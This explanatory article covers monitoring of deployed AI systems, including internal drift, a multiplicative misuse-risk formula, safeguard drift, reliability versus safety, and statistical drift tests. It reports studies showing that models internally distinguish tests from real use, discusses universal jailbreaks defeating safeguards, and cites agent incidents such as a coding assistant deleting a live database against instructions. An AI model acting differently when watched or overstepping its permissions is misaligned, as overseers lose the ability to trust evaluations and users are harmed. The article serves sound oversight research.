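# Monitoring deployed AI systems: technical drift and the size of the risk

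## What does monitoring a deployed AI system involve?

Post-deployment monitoring is any repeated measurement of an artificial intelligence (AI) system after people have put it to real use. It ranges from simply timing the system's answers to having a specialist check a sample of them every week, and includes counting user complaints and searching usage logs for fraud. The practice is older than modern AI. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces it to DevOps, a way of working that builds automated testing into the whole life of a program. Software developers were settling on DevOps by 2008, and MLOps later applied the same approach to machine-learning systems. Those tools cover only a small part of what more advanced AI systems require.

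A model is one part of a deployed AI system. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary between "model" and "system" ambiguous. For today's neural networks, they propose that a model consists of its architecture and its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system because it combines several models with a chat window, web access and links to other applications.

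One model can also be part of two systems. In June 2026 Anthropic described its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as the same underlying model, so it expected them to score alike on its tests for deception and similar misbehaviour. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on later versions, attributes the difference between them to classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless, which Anthropic added to Fable. A test of the model alone would not show what the classifiers block. Similarly, when a Chinese court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat over obscene material, it blamed them rather than the underlying model, because components they had added around the model had elicited the material.

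### Why testing before release is not enough

Developers test most systems before release, often with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. These tests only partly predict what happens once a system is in use, so monitoring is still needed. Monitoring begins when the system is at least partly in operation, which includes a limited pilot.

One difficulty is that the same input can produce different outputs. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), repeated runs of identical prompts, under settings meant to remove randomness, gave distinct outputs about a quarter of the time for gpt-4o-mini and about a tenth of the time for llama3.1-8b. "Drift" here means variation between runs of an unchanged system. Both models are small and now old, and the study compared wording, so answers with the same meaning could count as different. The cause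 lies mostly outside the model. *Dating the Model* (2026) notes that a language model is strictly speaking a deterministic function, and in its experiments the outputs were identical across runs as long as the date in the system prompt (the hidden instructions that precede a conversation) stayed fixed. But users of a hosted model rarely control the date, the type of chip or the number of requests the server processes together.

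An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools, can pass a test in one run and fail it in the next although nobody has changed anything. Developers may then be unable to tell a real defect from chance variation in sampling, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026). To decide which variation matters, *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) proposes asking whether it alters a property that the surrounding process depends on. Refusing a refund in different words is harmless, but granting it in one run and refusing it in the next is a problem.

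Test results before release also do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". Some benchmarks are out of date or cover only a narrow set of tasks, and some of their questions have leaked into training data, which inflates the scores. Rao and colleagues list problems that surfaced only in use, including invented citations in court documents and an airline chatbot whose bad advice left the airline liable. The gap is wider for agents because their surroundings can change unpredictably even during a session, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes.

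A newer difficulty is that some models internally distinguish tests from ordinary use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They derived a direction in each model's internal activity from 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They then tested whether position along that direction separated real users' conversations from the questions of an honesty benchmark. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, every model scored above 0.7 at its best layer. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of this awareness when graded by a second model, so someone reading only the outputs would rarely notice it.

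The effect of this on safety is less clear. Heidari and colleagues measured how models talk about testing, not whether they treat real users worse. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model, mentions being tested far more often than its predecessors and appears largely able to distinguish tests from real use internally, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. But such remarks have already interfered with testing. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of one leading model because the model remarked on being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

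### Two questions about a system in use

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts an assistant on its website to answer questions about medicines, and a pharmacist checks 200 of its answers each month. The chain needs to find out whether the assistant still works as well as it did and how much harm it could now cause.

The monthly check addresses the first. If customers begin to ask about a drug that came out after the model's training, the share of correct answers may fall. That would be internal drift, a change over time in a deployed system's inputs, outputs or performance, measured on the system itself. The pharmacist's verdicts serve as ground truth, the correct answer or real outcome used to check an output. Rao and colleagues quote *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025), which describes ground truth after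 deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". This is one reason to use statistical tests that look for changes in the inputs alone.

The answer to the second question can change while the pharmacist's score stays put. The chain might connect the assistant to its system for repeat prescriptions, or someone might publish a phrasing that gets around its refusals. External risk is the expected harm that a system makes possible in the world, given its users, its tools and the defences it meets. Several things go into it:

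- Capability is what the system can do when someone tries to get it to do so. The assistant may be able to explain which medicines are dangerous together, whether or not anybody has asked.
- Exposure is how often, by how many people and in what settings people use the system. A national launch raises it overnight.
- Severity is how much harm follows if a harmful event happens. A wrong answer about cough sweets and one about blood thinners are both single errors in the pharmacist's tally.
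- A safeguard is a measure that makes harmful use or behaviour less likely to succeed, such as training the model to refuse, a filter or an account ban.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines risk more briefly, as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. Under this definition, capability, exposure and safeguards mostly affect the probability.

Different organizations hold the evidence needed for this monitoring. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts the information available after deployment into data on how a model is integrated and used, on usage within particular applications, and on impacts and incidents. In the pharmacy's case, the model's developer would hold the first kind and the pharmacy the second. Perhaps only a hospital would know whether a customer was harmed, and it might not know that an AI system had given the advice.

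### The NIST survey and its six categories

The survey by Rao and colleagues, which NIST published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, came from the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI staff began with 23 papers and drafted a set of monitoring categories, partly by comparing their own list with lists from three language models. In April and May 2025, CAISI held three online workshops: one for 33 experts from federal agencies, one for 26 from universities, companies and civil society, and one for 157 members of the NIST AI Consortium. (These figures add up to 216, but the appendix that lists them gives a total of over 250.) Participants in the largest workshop had to propose their own categories before they saw CAISI's. The reading list meanwhile grew to 87 papers, none later than June 2025, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme.

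This makes the survey good evidence of what practitioners found difficult in the spring of 2025, but much weaker evidence of how widespread monitoring is. The survey does not test whether any method works. The workshop quotations come from notes because CAISI made no recordings.

Six categories emerged. The table gives NIST's guiding question for each, with an example from the imaginary pharmacy.

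| Category | NIST's question | Example | Mainly informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of sampled answers that the pharmacist accepts | Internal drift |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Response times and hours of outage | Internal drift |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | How often customers act on an answer without reading the leaflet | Both |
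| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Share of attempts to get around a refusal that succeed | External risk |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Whether the logs keep health details longer than the law allows | Depends on the rule |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Whether harmful errors fall mostly on one group of customers | External risk |

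The last column is an interpretation, because NIST does not divide its categories between drift and risk and concedes that they overlap. Human factors is the hardest category to place. A survey of whether customers understand the answers concerns quality, but one workshop participant raised a question of exposure and severity by asking whether the users were children, elderly people in care or doctors, because that "changes the stakes". Security monitoring is most informative about safeguards, though an attack can also degrade ordinary performance. Workshop participants discussed human factors comparatively more, while the papers covered security more. Operational and compliance monitoring received less attention in both.

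The "large-scale impacts" category in Rao and colleagues' scheme covers only part of external risk. They define it as measuring properties of the system that have wide downstream effects. To keep the survey tractable, they limit all of it to an AI system and the components that interact with it directly, which excludes societal indicators, broader economic trends and the spread of AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a separate term, ecosystem monitoring, for the study of how people use AI systems in the world and with what impacts.

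The restriction is sensible for an organisation that can log its own system and little else, but it leaves out much of the external risk. The pharmacy could carry out all six kinds of monitoring and still not know whether poisonings in the region had risen, or whether a person who wanted to cause harm could have found the same advice in a library. With open-weight models, even the system itself is hard to monitor, because copies run on other people's machines. A workshop participant called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

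### An immature field

Rao and colleagues' main finding is that everyone they consulted agreed that monitoring is needed, but best practices, validated methods and common terminology are still "nascent". Participants complained that they had no standards for judging their monitoring and no vetted list of tools. Some did not know what to do once a monitor had found an anomaly. Terminology varies, with incident databases each applying their own criteria and international standards defining an AI system differently from the EU's AI Act. Customers may not pay for monitoring as an extra feature, and companies have reasons to keep unflattering results private.

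Monitoring appears limited even in medicine, where one might expect it to be strongest. Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for surveillance after deployment. A company without such a plan may still monitor its tool, but outsiders have few commitments to hold the company to.

The most basic question the survey leaves open is who should monitor deployed systems and who must act on what they find. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) offers one possible division of labour for health care, in which developers track the system's drift and stability, while the organisations that adopt it check the safety of clinical work or, for consumer products, of users. This roughly matches the distinction between internal drift and external risk. Its weakness, which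 the paper acknowledges, is that each side's data may be kept separate from the other's. Outside evaluators could in principle connect the two, but workshop participants said third-party evaluations are often one-off events.

There is also no agreement on what to monitor. Participants asked whether monitoring effort should depend on the level of risk or the particular use, and when an AI feature in an ordinary commercial product is too minor to monitor. Legal duties determine the answer for some systems, but not for many others.

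On how often to monitor, one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others asked whether checks should follow a calendar or respond to events. Berglund, whom Rao and colleagues quote, asks what should trigger a new evaluation and whether evaluations should stop once more powerful models are in use. The two questions about the pharmacy's assistant probably call for different timing. A monthly sample suits a slow decline in accuracy, but a new connection to the prescription system changes the possible harm on the day it goes live. The pharmacist's next check could be up to a month away, and it might show nothing wrong even then.

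## Why can a system stay reliable while the risk from it grows?

A reliable system keeps doing what its users ask. The harm it makes possible also depends on what they ask, how many of them there are, and what they can do with the answers. A check of the system's accuracy may not reveal any of these.

Expected harm is the harm in each possible outcome, multiplied by that outcome's probability and summed over all outcomes. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continually, defines risk this way and points out that it does not describe a model in isolation. The probabilities depend on where the system is used and who uses it, so the same system can carry different risks in two different settings.

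### A formula for misuse

Where somebody uses a system to cause harm on purpose, the expected harm per month is roughly a product of five factors:

R = N × a × s × u × L

- N is the number of requests the system receives in a month.
- a is the share of those requests that come from people seeking to cause harm.
- s is the chance that the safeguards fail to stop such a request.
- u is the chance that the help changes the outcome, so that an attempt succeeds which would otherwise have failed.
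- L is the average loss per success of this kind.

Each factor applies only to the cases that remain after the one before it, so u concerns only the harmful requests that got past the safeguards. The people who are best at evading safeguards may also be those who need the help least, in which case a value of u averaged over all harmful requests would be too high. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) handles a similar problem in the same way. It multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt does. It breaks the chance of success into steps and uses experts' estimates of how likely each step is, given that the previous one worked. The product is total damage, which the paper compares with and without AI, whereas u counts only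 the difference that AI makes.

The numbers in this example are invented. A general-purpose assistant receives 100 million requests a month, and 1 in 100,000 comes from someone trying to cause harm. The safeguards fail on 2% of these 1,000 harmful requests, so 20 get an answer, and the answer changes the outcome in 0.1% of those cases. That adds 0.02 successes a month, or about one every four years. If each does $5 million of harm, R is $100,000 a month.

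A year later, the number of requests has tripled. u has risen to 1%, perhaps because someone has published a tool that lets the assistant carry out steps that users previously did by hand. There are now 3,000 harmful requests, 60 of which get through, and 0.6 attempts a month succeed because of the help. R is $3 million, thirty times higher than before, although the assistant is just as accurate and its safeguards still fail 2% of the time.

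A quality check would almost certainly miss this. A random sample of 10,000 conversations contains, on average, 0.1 harmful requests. Even if the assistant began to handle every harmful request differently, its overall accuracy could change by at most 0.001 percentage points. Waiting for incidents is not much better. If successes occur independently, a month with 0.6 expected successes has about a 55% chance of having none.

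By comparison, a customer-support bot might handle 10,000 tickets a month, with each error costing its owner $5. If its accuracy falls from 92% to 80%, errors rise from 800 to 2,000 a month and cost the owner an extra $6,000. This is a clear case of internal drift. Even a monthly check of 200 tickets would probably reveal the 12-point drop, because chance alone seldom moves the score of a sample that size by more than five or six points from one month to the next.

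So the easily seen change costs $6,000, while the nearly invisible one costs $2.9 million. Other numbers would reverse the order, since the same fall in accuracy across ten million tickets would cost $6 million. The example proves only that the two measurements can rank the same changes differently. How often they do so in practice depends on the real values of the factors, which are poorly known. According to Computer Weekly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds too little evidence on how to gauge how serious and common new risks are, or how soon they might arrive.

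### Dividing a rise in risk among its causes

A company that finds its risk has risen thirtyfold will want to know how much of the rise came from growth in use and how much from greater uplift (the improvement in a person's chance of achieving a harmful goal). If it changes one factor at a time, the answer depends on the order. If growth in use comes first, tripling N adds $200,000 and raising u then adds $2.7 million. If uplift comes first, raising u adds $900,000 and tripling N then adds $2 million.

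Logarithms get around this, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. Writing 0 for the old values and 1 for the new ones:

ln(R₁/R₀) = ln(N₁/N₀) + ln(a₁/a₀) + ln(s₁/s₀) + ln(u₁/u₀) + ln(L₁/L₀)

| Factor | Before | After | Ratio | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, requests a month | 100 million | 300 million | 3 | 1.10 |
| a, share seeking harm | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0 |
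| s, safeguards fail | 2% | 2% | 1 | 0 |
| u, help changes the outcome | 0.1% | 1% | 10 | 2.30 |
| L, loss per success | $5 million | $5 million | 1 | 0 |
| R, expected harm a month | $100,000 | $3 million | 30 | 3.40 |

Growth in use accounts for 1.10 of the 3.40 log units, or 32% of the rise, and uplift accounts for the other 68%. Dividing the $2.9 million rise by 3.40 gives about $853,000 per log unit, which is the logarithmic mean of the old and new risk. Growth in use therefore contributes about $0.94 million and uplift about $1.96 million, which add up to the full rise.

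Energy economists have long split changes in energy use into separate effects. *What Drives Energy Use?* (2026) divides changes in energy consumption per person among activity, intensity (energy used per unit of activity) and climate. Combined, these effects exactly equal the observed change.

Murray and colleagues derive the same rule from game theory. They use Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change. When they apply this to the logarithm of total risk, each Shapley value reduces to the logarithm of that factor's own gain, so no averaging is needed. Across their nine cyberattack scenarios, no factor was always the largest contributor, and the number of attempts per attacker never was. These results are weak evidence about real attacks because most of the estimates came from a language model simulating experts, and Murray and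 colleagues describe the output as illustrative.

The method has limits. If the company halves s while N doubles, the logarithms cancel, R stays the same and there is no rise to divide up, even though two important things have changed. Murray and colleagues therefore divide each logarithm by the sum of the logarithms' absolute values, which keeps opposing changes visible and gives a negative share to a factor that lowered the risk. The method does not work if a factor falls to zero, because zero has no logarithm. It also does not show why a factor changed. A single widely shared trick for evading safeguards could raise s directly and also raise a by attracting people who had not thought an attempt worthwhile.

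### Safeguards belong on both sides

The five factors don't divide neatly into internal drift and external risk. A provider can count N in its own logs, while L depends almost entirely on the outside world. But s is a property of the system that also directly affects the harm, so R doubles if s doubles. To measure s, the provider has a red team, people hired to get around the safeguards, send harmful requests and count how many succeed.

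Safeguard drift, a decline over time in how well the safeguards work, is therefore both internal drift and a rise in external risk. Two teams could both miss it. The team that tracks quality has no reason to look for it, since ordinary accuracy does not change, and the team that assesses risk may still be using the value of s from before the release.

The value of s can also rise when nobody has changed the system. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) note in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* that many more people look for ways around the safeguards after release, and that those who find one may share it even if they mean no harm. A red-team result from before release reflects only the methods the red team knew at the time.

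Clymer and colleagues model safeguards as slowing attackers down, rather than either blocking them or letting them through. In their model, risk is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the chance of success averaged over how long attackers are prepared to work. Safeguards increase the time needed to get each request answered, which lowers the chance of success for any given amount of effort. The uplift is the risk with the assistant minus the risk that would exist without it.

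Clymer and colleagues simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round the safeguards for any request. The risk climbs gradually as people make faster progress with harmful attempts that take weeks or months. With the settings in their example, it crosses the developer's limit three months after the jailbreak appears. A developer who kept testing the safeguards could have learned of the problem well before most of the harm. The three-month figure comes from what they call a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The delay exists only for harms that take sustained effort, and they leave harms that need just a few requests to future work.

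The factor u depends on both the model and the world. A more capable model usually raises u, and connecting a new tool to an unchanged model can raise it too. It falls if the likely targets fix the weakness that attackers were exploiting. If the model's advice is also available in every public library, u may be close to zero however capable the model is. This is one reason Murray and colleagues call capability assessments an "imperfect proxy" for risk.

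*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers track two kinds of indicator. Key risk indicators (KRIs) are measurable proxies for the level of a risk, such as the model's score on a set of dangerous tasks. The framework also recommends external KRIs, such as growth in the criminal use of language models or changes in the tools that people attach to them. Key control indicators (KCIs) measure how well safeguards work, for instance by counting jailbroken interactions per month.

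They add that once a developer has set the level of risk it will tolerate, each KRI threshold determines how good the KCI has to be. In the invented example, a company that wants to hold R at $100,000 a month after N has tripled and u has risen tenfold must cut s thirtyfold, from 2% to about 0.07%, even if its safeguards have not drifted.

### Reliability and safety in engineering

Safety engineers debated the difference between reliability and safety long before language models existed. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. If a requirement is wrong or incomplete, a system can meet it perfectly and still cause a loss.

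Leveson's example is the Mars Polar Lander. When its landing legs unfolded during descent, they produced a spurious signal, which was expected. The software treated the signal as a sign that the craft had landed and shut off the engines too early. The lander crashed even though its legs and software had both worked as specified.

Leveson's 2020 column in Communications of the ACM gives a simpler example that is closer to the situation of a deployed AI system. Firing a gun in an empty desert is safe if the shooter points it away from themselves, but doing the same in a crowded shopping mall is not, even though the gun is equally reliable in both places. Software can also become unsafe when people use it in a new setting. The guidance software was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket, but reusing it in the Ariane 5 led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite.

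A machine designed to stop safely whenever a part breaks may also be unreliable without being dangerous. Leveson concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". But according to the notes for Fort Hays State University's *CSCI 441*, a course that draws on Ian Sommerville's textbook *Software Engineering*, reliability is essential for safety, though not enough.

For AI misuse, the answer seems to depend on the part of the system. A model that fails at half of all hacking tasks is less dangerous than a reliable one would be, which supports Leveson's view. The textbook's view fits better for a filter meant to stop harmful requests, because the filter has to work nearly every time.

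Leveson would probably not accept the formula R = N × a × s × u × L either. In the column, Leveson argues against assessing safety by combining the failure probabilities of components, because most such assessments cover only random hardware failures, treat them as independent and ignore accidents in which nothing failed. Leveson bases this view on hundreds of accident reports and adds that, in virtually every case, the system's risk assessment had ruled the accident out.

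That is a serious warning against trusting a low total, but it does not show how often such assessments are wrong, because accident reports cover only systems that had accidents. The formula is more reliable for showing whether a change raises or lowers the risk than for estimating the risk in dollars. Murray and colleagues make a more modest case for publishing numbers, which is that experts can then see exactly where they disagree. They advise against basing decisions on the exact values for now.

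A safe arrangement can become unsafe without anyone deciding that it should. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as having three limits: the points at which the business fails, the workload becomes unacceptable and the work stops being safe. Managers push to lower costs, and staff look for ways to reduce effort. Both pressures move everyday practice away from the first two limits, which people can feel, and towards the safety limit, which they mostly cannot.

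Layers of protection help hide the growing risk. When one defence lapses, the others still hold, so nothing visible happens and nobody has a reason to repair it. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Leveson mentions that a sister ship had sailed with open doors a few years earlier and arrived without incident.

AI safeguards often come in layers, like those of the ships and chemical plants Rasmussen wrote about. Suppose the 2% in the example arises as follows. The model fails to refuse 20% of harmful requests, a filter misses 20% of those, and account bans come too late to stop half of those that get through. Customers complain that the filter blocks innocent questions, so the company loosens it until it misses 80%. This raises s to 8% and quadruples the risk. With the other factors at their original values,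 the expected number of successes rises from 0.02 to 0.08 a month. But the company is still more likely than not to get through the next six months without one, and it would then conclude that the change had been harmless.

Rasmussen doubts that adding a wider margin of safety solves this, because people adapt to the margin and use it up. The more promising remedy is to make the limits of safe operation visible to the people working near them. For layered AI safeguards, that would mean testing each layer separately instead of waiting for all of them to fail together. Rasmussen's account rests mostly on accidents examined after the fact, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. It explains how organisations get into trouble but not how often, and it offers little evidence about those that drifted and recovered.

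### When is reliability a fair stand-in for safety?

However, unreliable systems do harm people. According to ASIS International, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts malfunctions in their own category, alongside misuse and systemic risks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several cases. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. Nobody was misusing these systems. The risk of this kind of harm depends partly on the error rate, so monitoring errors tracks part of that risk.

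Rabanser and colleagues also separate reliability from capability, which they measure as average accuracy. They define twelve measures under four headings:

- consistency, or whether repeated runs give the same result
- robustness to rewording, faults and changed data formats
- predictability, or whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results
- safety, or how often the agent breaks rules and how badly

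Accuracy does not show whether an agent succeeds on the same tasks each time. One measure of this consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the success rate on a task over repeated runs. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. An agent with a 60% chance of success on every task has the same accuracy but scores 0.04, and its owner cannot know which tasks to avoid giving it.

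One study tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on a benchmark of general assistance and one of simulated customer service, running each task five times. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little, and hardly at all on the general tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The study covers only two benchmarks and uses one agent setup for each, so the gap between the gains in accuracy and reliability could well differ elsewhere.

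Reliability needs to be measured separately from capability. Rabanser and colleagues grant that an agent capable enough never to fail would also be reliable, but current agents are a long way from that.

They leave safety out of their overall reliability score and calculate it separately, as one minus the product of a violation's probability and its expected severity. An average would hide the catastrophes caused by an agent that behaves well the other 99% of the time. They also exclude deliberate attacks from the study, and caution that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that its user does not share.

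Better reliability can increase the risk from misuse. Suppose an unsupervised agent carries out an attack with ten steps, all of which must succeed. If the agent completes each step 80% of the time, the attack succeeds in about 11% of cases. At 95% per step, it succeeds in about 60%. An engineer would record this change as an improvement in reliability, even though u would have risen more than fivefold.

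Reliability is a fair proxy for safety when the harm comes from the system's mistakes, the score gives serious mistakes more weight than trivial ones, and the users, tools and environment are roughly the same as at the last check. Reliability matters most where no human reviews the output. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when working alone.

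Leveson allows one further exception, for a system whose only goal is safety. A filter for harmful requests comes close to that, but the figure that matters is the share of harmful requests it stops, rather than its overall accuracy. If 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, a filter that blocks nothing is right 99.999% of the time.

By these tests, the monthly score in the pharmacy example is a reasonable guide to the danger for customers who ask honest questions, provided the pharmacist counts a wrong answer about blood thinners as worse than one about cough sweets. But the score doesn't measure the danger from a customer who wants to poison someone, because a more accurate assistant may be more useful to that customer.

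## How do statistical monitors detect drift in a predictive model?

Drift is easiest to define for a predictive model, which estimates an outcome that later either happens or doesn't. Suppose a hospital uses a risk score to estimate each patient's chance of being readmitted within 30 days of discharge. The inputs include age, earlier admissions and blood results. The label, or ground truth for a single case, is whether the patient was readmitted in that time.

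Three things can change once the score is in use:

- Data drift is a change in the distribution of the inputs, meaning how often each value occurs. The hospital might start taking patients from a large care home, so that more of them are over 80.
- Label shift is a change in how often the outcome occurs, while patients with a given outcome look the same as before. A bad flu season can do this.
- Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. If nurses begin to visit frail patients at home, a frail patient is less likely to return than an identical patient was last year.

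Data drift is a change in P(X), the distribution of the inputs. Label shift is a change in P(Y), the distribution of the labels, while P(X | Y), the distribution of inputs for each label, stays the same. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the inputs.

Not everyone uses these names the same way. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 academic and industry sources, uses "label drift" for a change in the model's predictions. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) gives the view of an expert group hosted by the UK's medicines regulator. The group counts a change in the model's decision threshold as concept drift, even though nothing about the patients has changed.

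Real changes are seldom of only one type. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of an epidemic, in which a disease becomes more common and its symptoms may also change as the virus mutates. A model can also cause its own drift. A sepsis warning that leads doctors to treat patients earlier may change the patients' physiology, the doctors' behaviour and the link between inputs and outcomes at once. Rotalinti and colleagues consider how to determine each cause's share of a fall in performance an unsolved problem.

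### Comparing old data with new

The population stability index (PSI), a standard measure in credit scoring, sorts cases into groups and compares each group's share of the total in two periods:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of cases in group i in the reference data and qᵢ is its share in the live data. The hospital might use three age groups:

| Age group | Reference share | Live share | Difference | Logarithm of the ratio | Contribution |
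|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| 65 to 79 | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 and over | 20% | 30% | +0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.063 |

A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a large change, so the hospital would do nothing. But the rule ignores the number of patients. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in five with 100 patients in each period, but less than once in a million with 1,000. The index also depends on how patients are grouped. If the average age in the oldest group rose from 82 to 92, the index would stay the same because those patients would still be in that group.

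The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test works without dividing patients into groups. For every age, it compares the share of earlier patients who are that age or younger with the same share of later patients, and takes the largest gap. In the example, 50% of the earlier patients and 40% of the later ones are under 65, so the largest gap is at least 0.10. A gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 0.06 with 1,000 patients in each period, or about 0.19 with 100 in each.

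A hospital that tests 40 inputs separately at the 5% level has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm, if the inputs are independent and nothing has changed. To reduce this risk, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each input is tested at the 0.125% level. Separate tests can still miss a change in the relationship between inputs. Rotalinti and colleagues give the example of age and obesity, whose relationship may change as diets do. The distribution of each could stay the same while their joint distribution changed.

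Training a classifier to tell old data from new can reveal such combinations. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, split both the old and the new records in half, train the classifier on one half of each and test it on the rest. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess. Suppose the hospital holds back 200 old and 200 new records, and the classifier gets 228 of the 400 right. Guessing would do that well only about three times in a thousand, so the records have probably changed. The classifier can also rank the records by how confidently it assigns them to the new period, which helps staff choose which to inspect first.

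### Adding up small changes

A slow decline may never produce one alarming week. The CUSUM method (short for cumulative sum) keeps a running total of small excesses:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

In this formula, xₜ is the latest measurement, μ is its normal value and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total, S, never falls below zero, so a long run of good measurements does not offset later problems. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h.

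Suppose staff check 100 predictions a week and normally find 13 errors. They set k at 2 and h at 10. Over six weeks they find 14, 12, 18, 17, 19 and 18 errors, which gives totals of 0, 0, 3, 5, 9 and 12. The sixth week's figures trigger the alarm. A rule that looked at each week alone, with the usual limit of three standard deviations, would not have raised an alarm because it requires more than 23 errors in a week. Each label takes 30 days to arrive, so the hospital would learn of the problem about two months after it began.

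Raising h reduces false alarms but delays detection. The same method can track an input, such as average age, which is available immediately. Dolin and colleagues cite its use for detecting input drift in medical AI.

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent measurements and repeatedly checks whether an older part and a newer part have different averages. If they do, it discards the older part, so nobody has to decide in advance how far back to look.

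### Harmless shifts and hidden failures

How data drift affects accuracy depends on where the model is weak. The change in the table above has a PSI of 0.063 regardless of how accurate the risk score is in each age group. If the score is right for 87% of patients in every group, overall accuracy stays at 87% after the change. If it is right for 95% of the youngest group, 90% of the middle group and 80% of the oldest, overall accuracy falls from 90.5% to 89%.

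Rabanser and colleagues found a clear case of harmless drift in a collection of photographs of objects. The old images showed each object from angles within one half of a full turn, and the new images showed it from the other half. Their tests detected the difference, but it did not hurt the accuracy of the object-recognition model. They also found that the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, differ slightly. The sixes in the training set lean a little further to the right. The evidence for this difference was overwhelming, but it had no practical effect on accuracy.

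People are not good at guessing which changes in the data will matter. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean digits and then gave it distorted ones. Moving the digits within the frame looks like the mildest change to a human eye, but it consistently pushed the error past a ten-point limit, while blurring them or drawing zigzags over them did not.

Small technical changes can be just as damaging in a clinic. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a study of an AI system for breast cancer screening. A software update to the mammography machines altered the images, and the share of women the system would have recalled for further tests tripled, even though the model had not changed.

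Concept drift causes the opposite problem, in which accuracy falls sharply while the inputs look the same. Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 patients each month, 300 of them frail. The risk score gives each frail patient an 80% chance of returning and everyone else a 10% chance. At first these probabilities are exactly right, and 240 frail patients and 70 others return. If the hospital predicts that every patient scoring above 50% will return, it is right about 240 frail patients and 630 others, or 87% of the total.

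Then the nurses start their home visits, and only 60 frail patients come back. The predictions are now right for 60 frail patients and 630 others, or 69%. But the same kinds of patients are still going home, so the PSI and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap are both zero, apart from chance variation. A classifier could not distinguish the old records from the new. The model's predictions haven't changed either, so monitoring them would not reveal the drop in accuracy.

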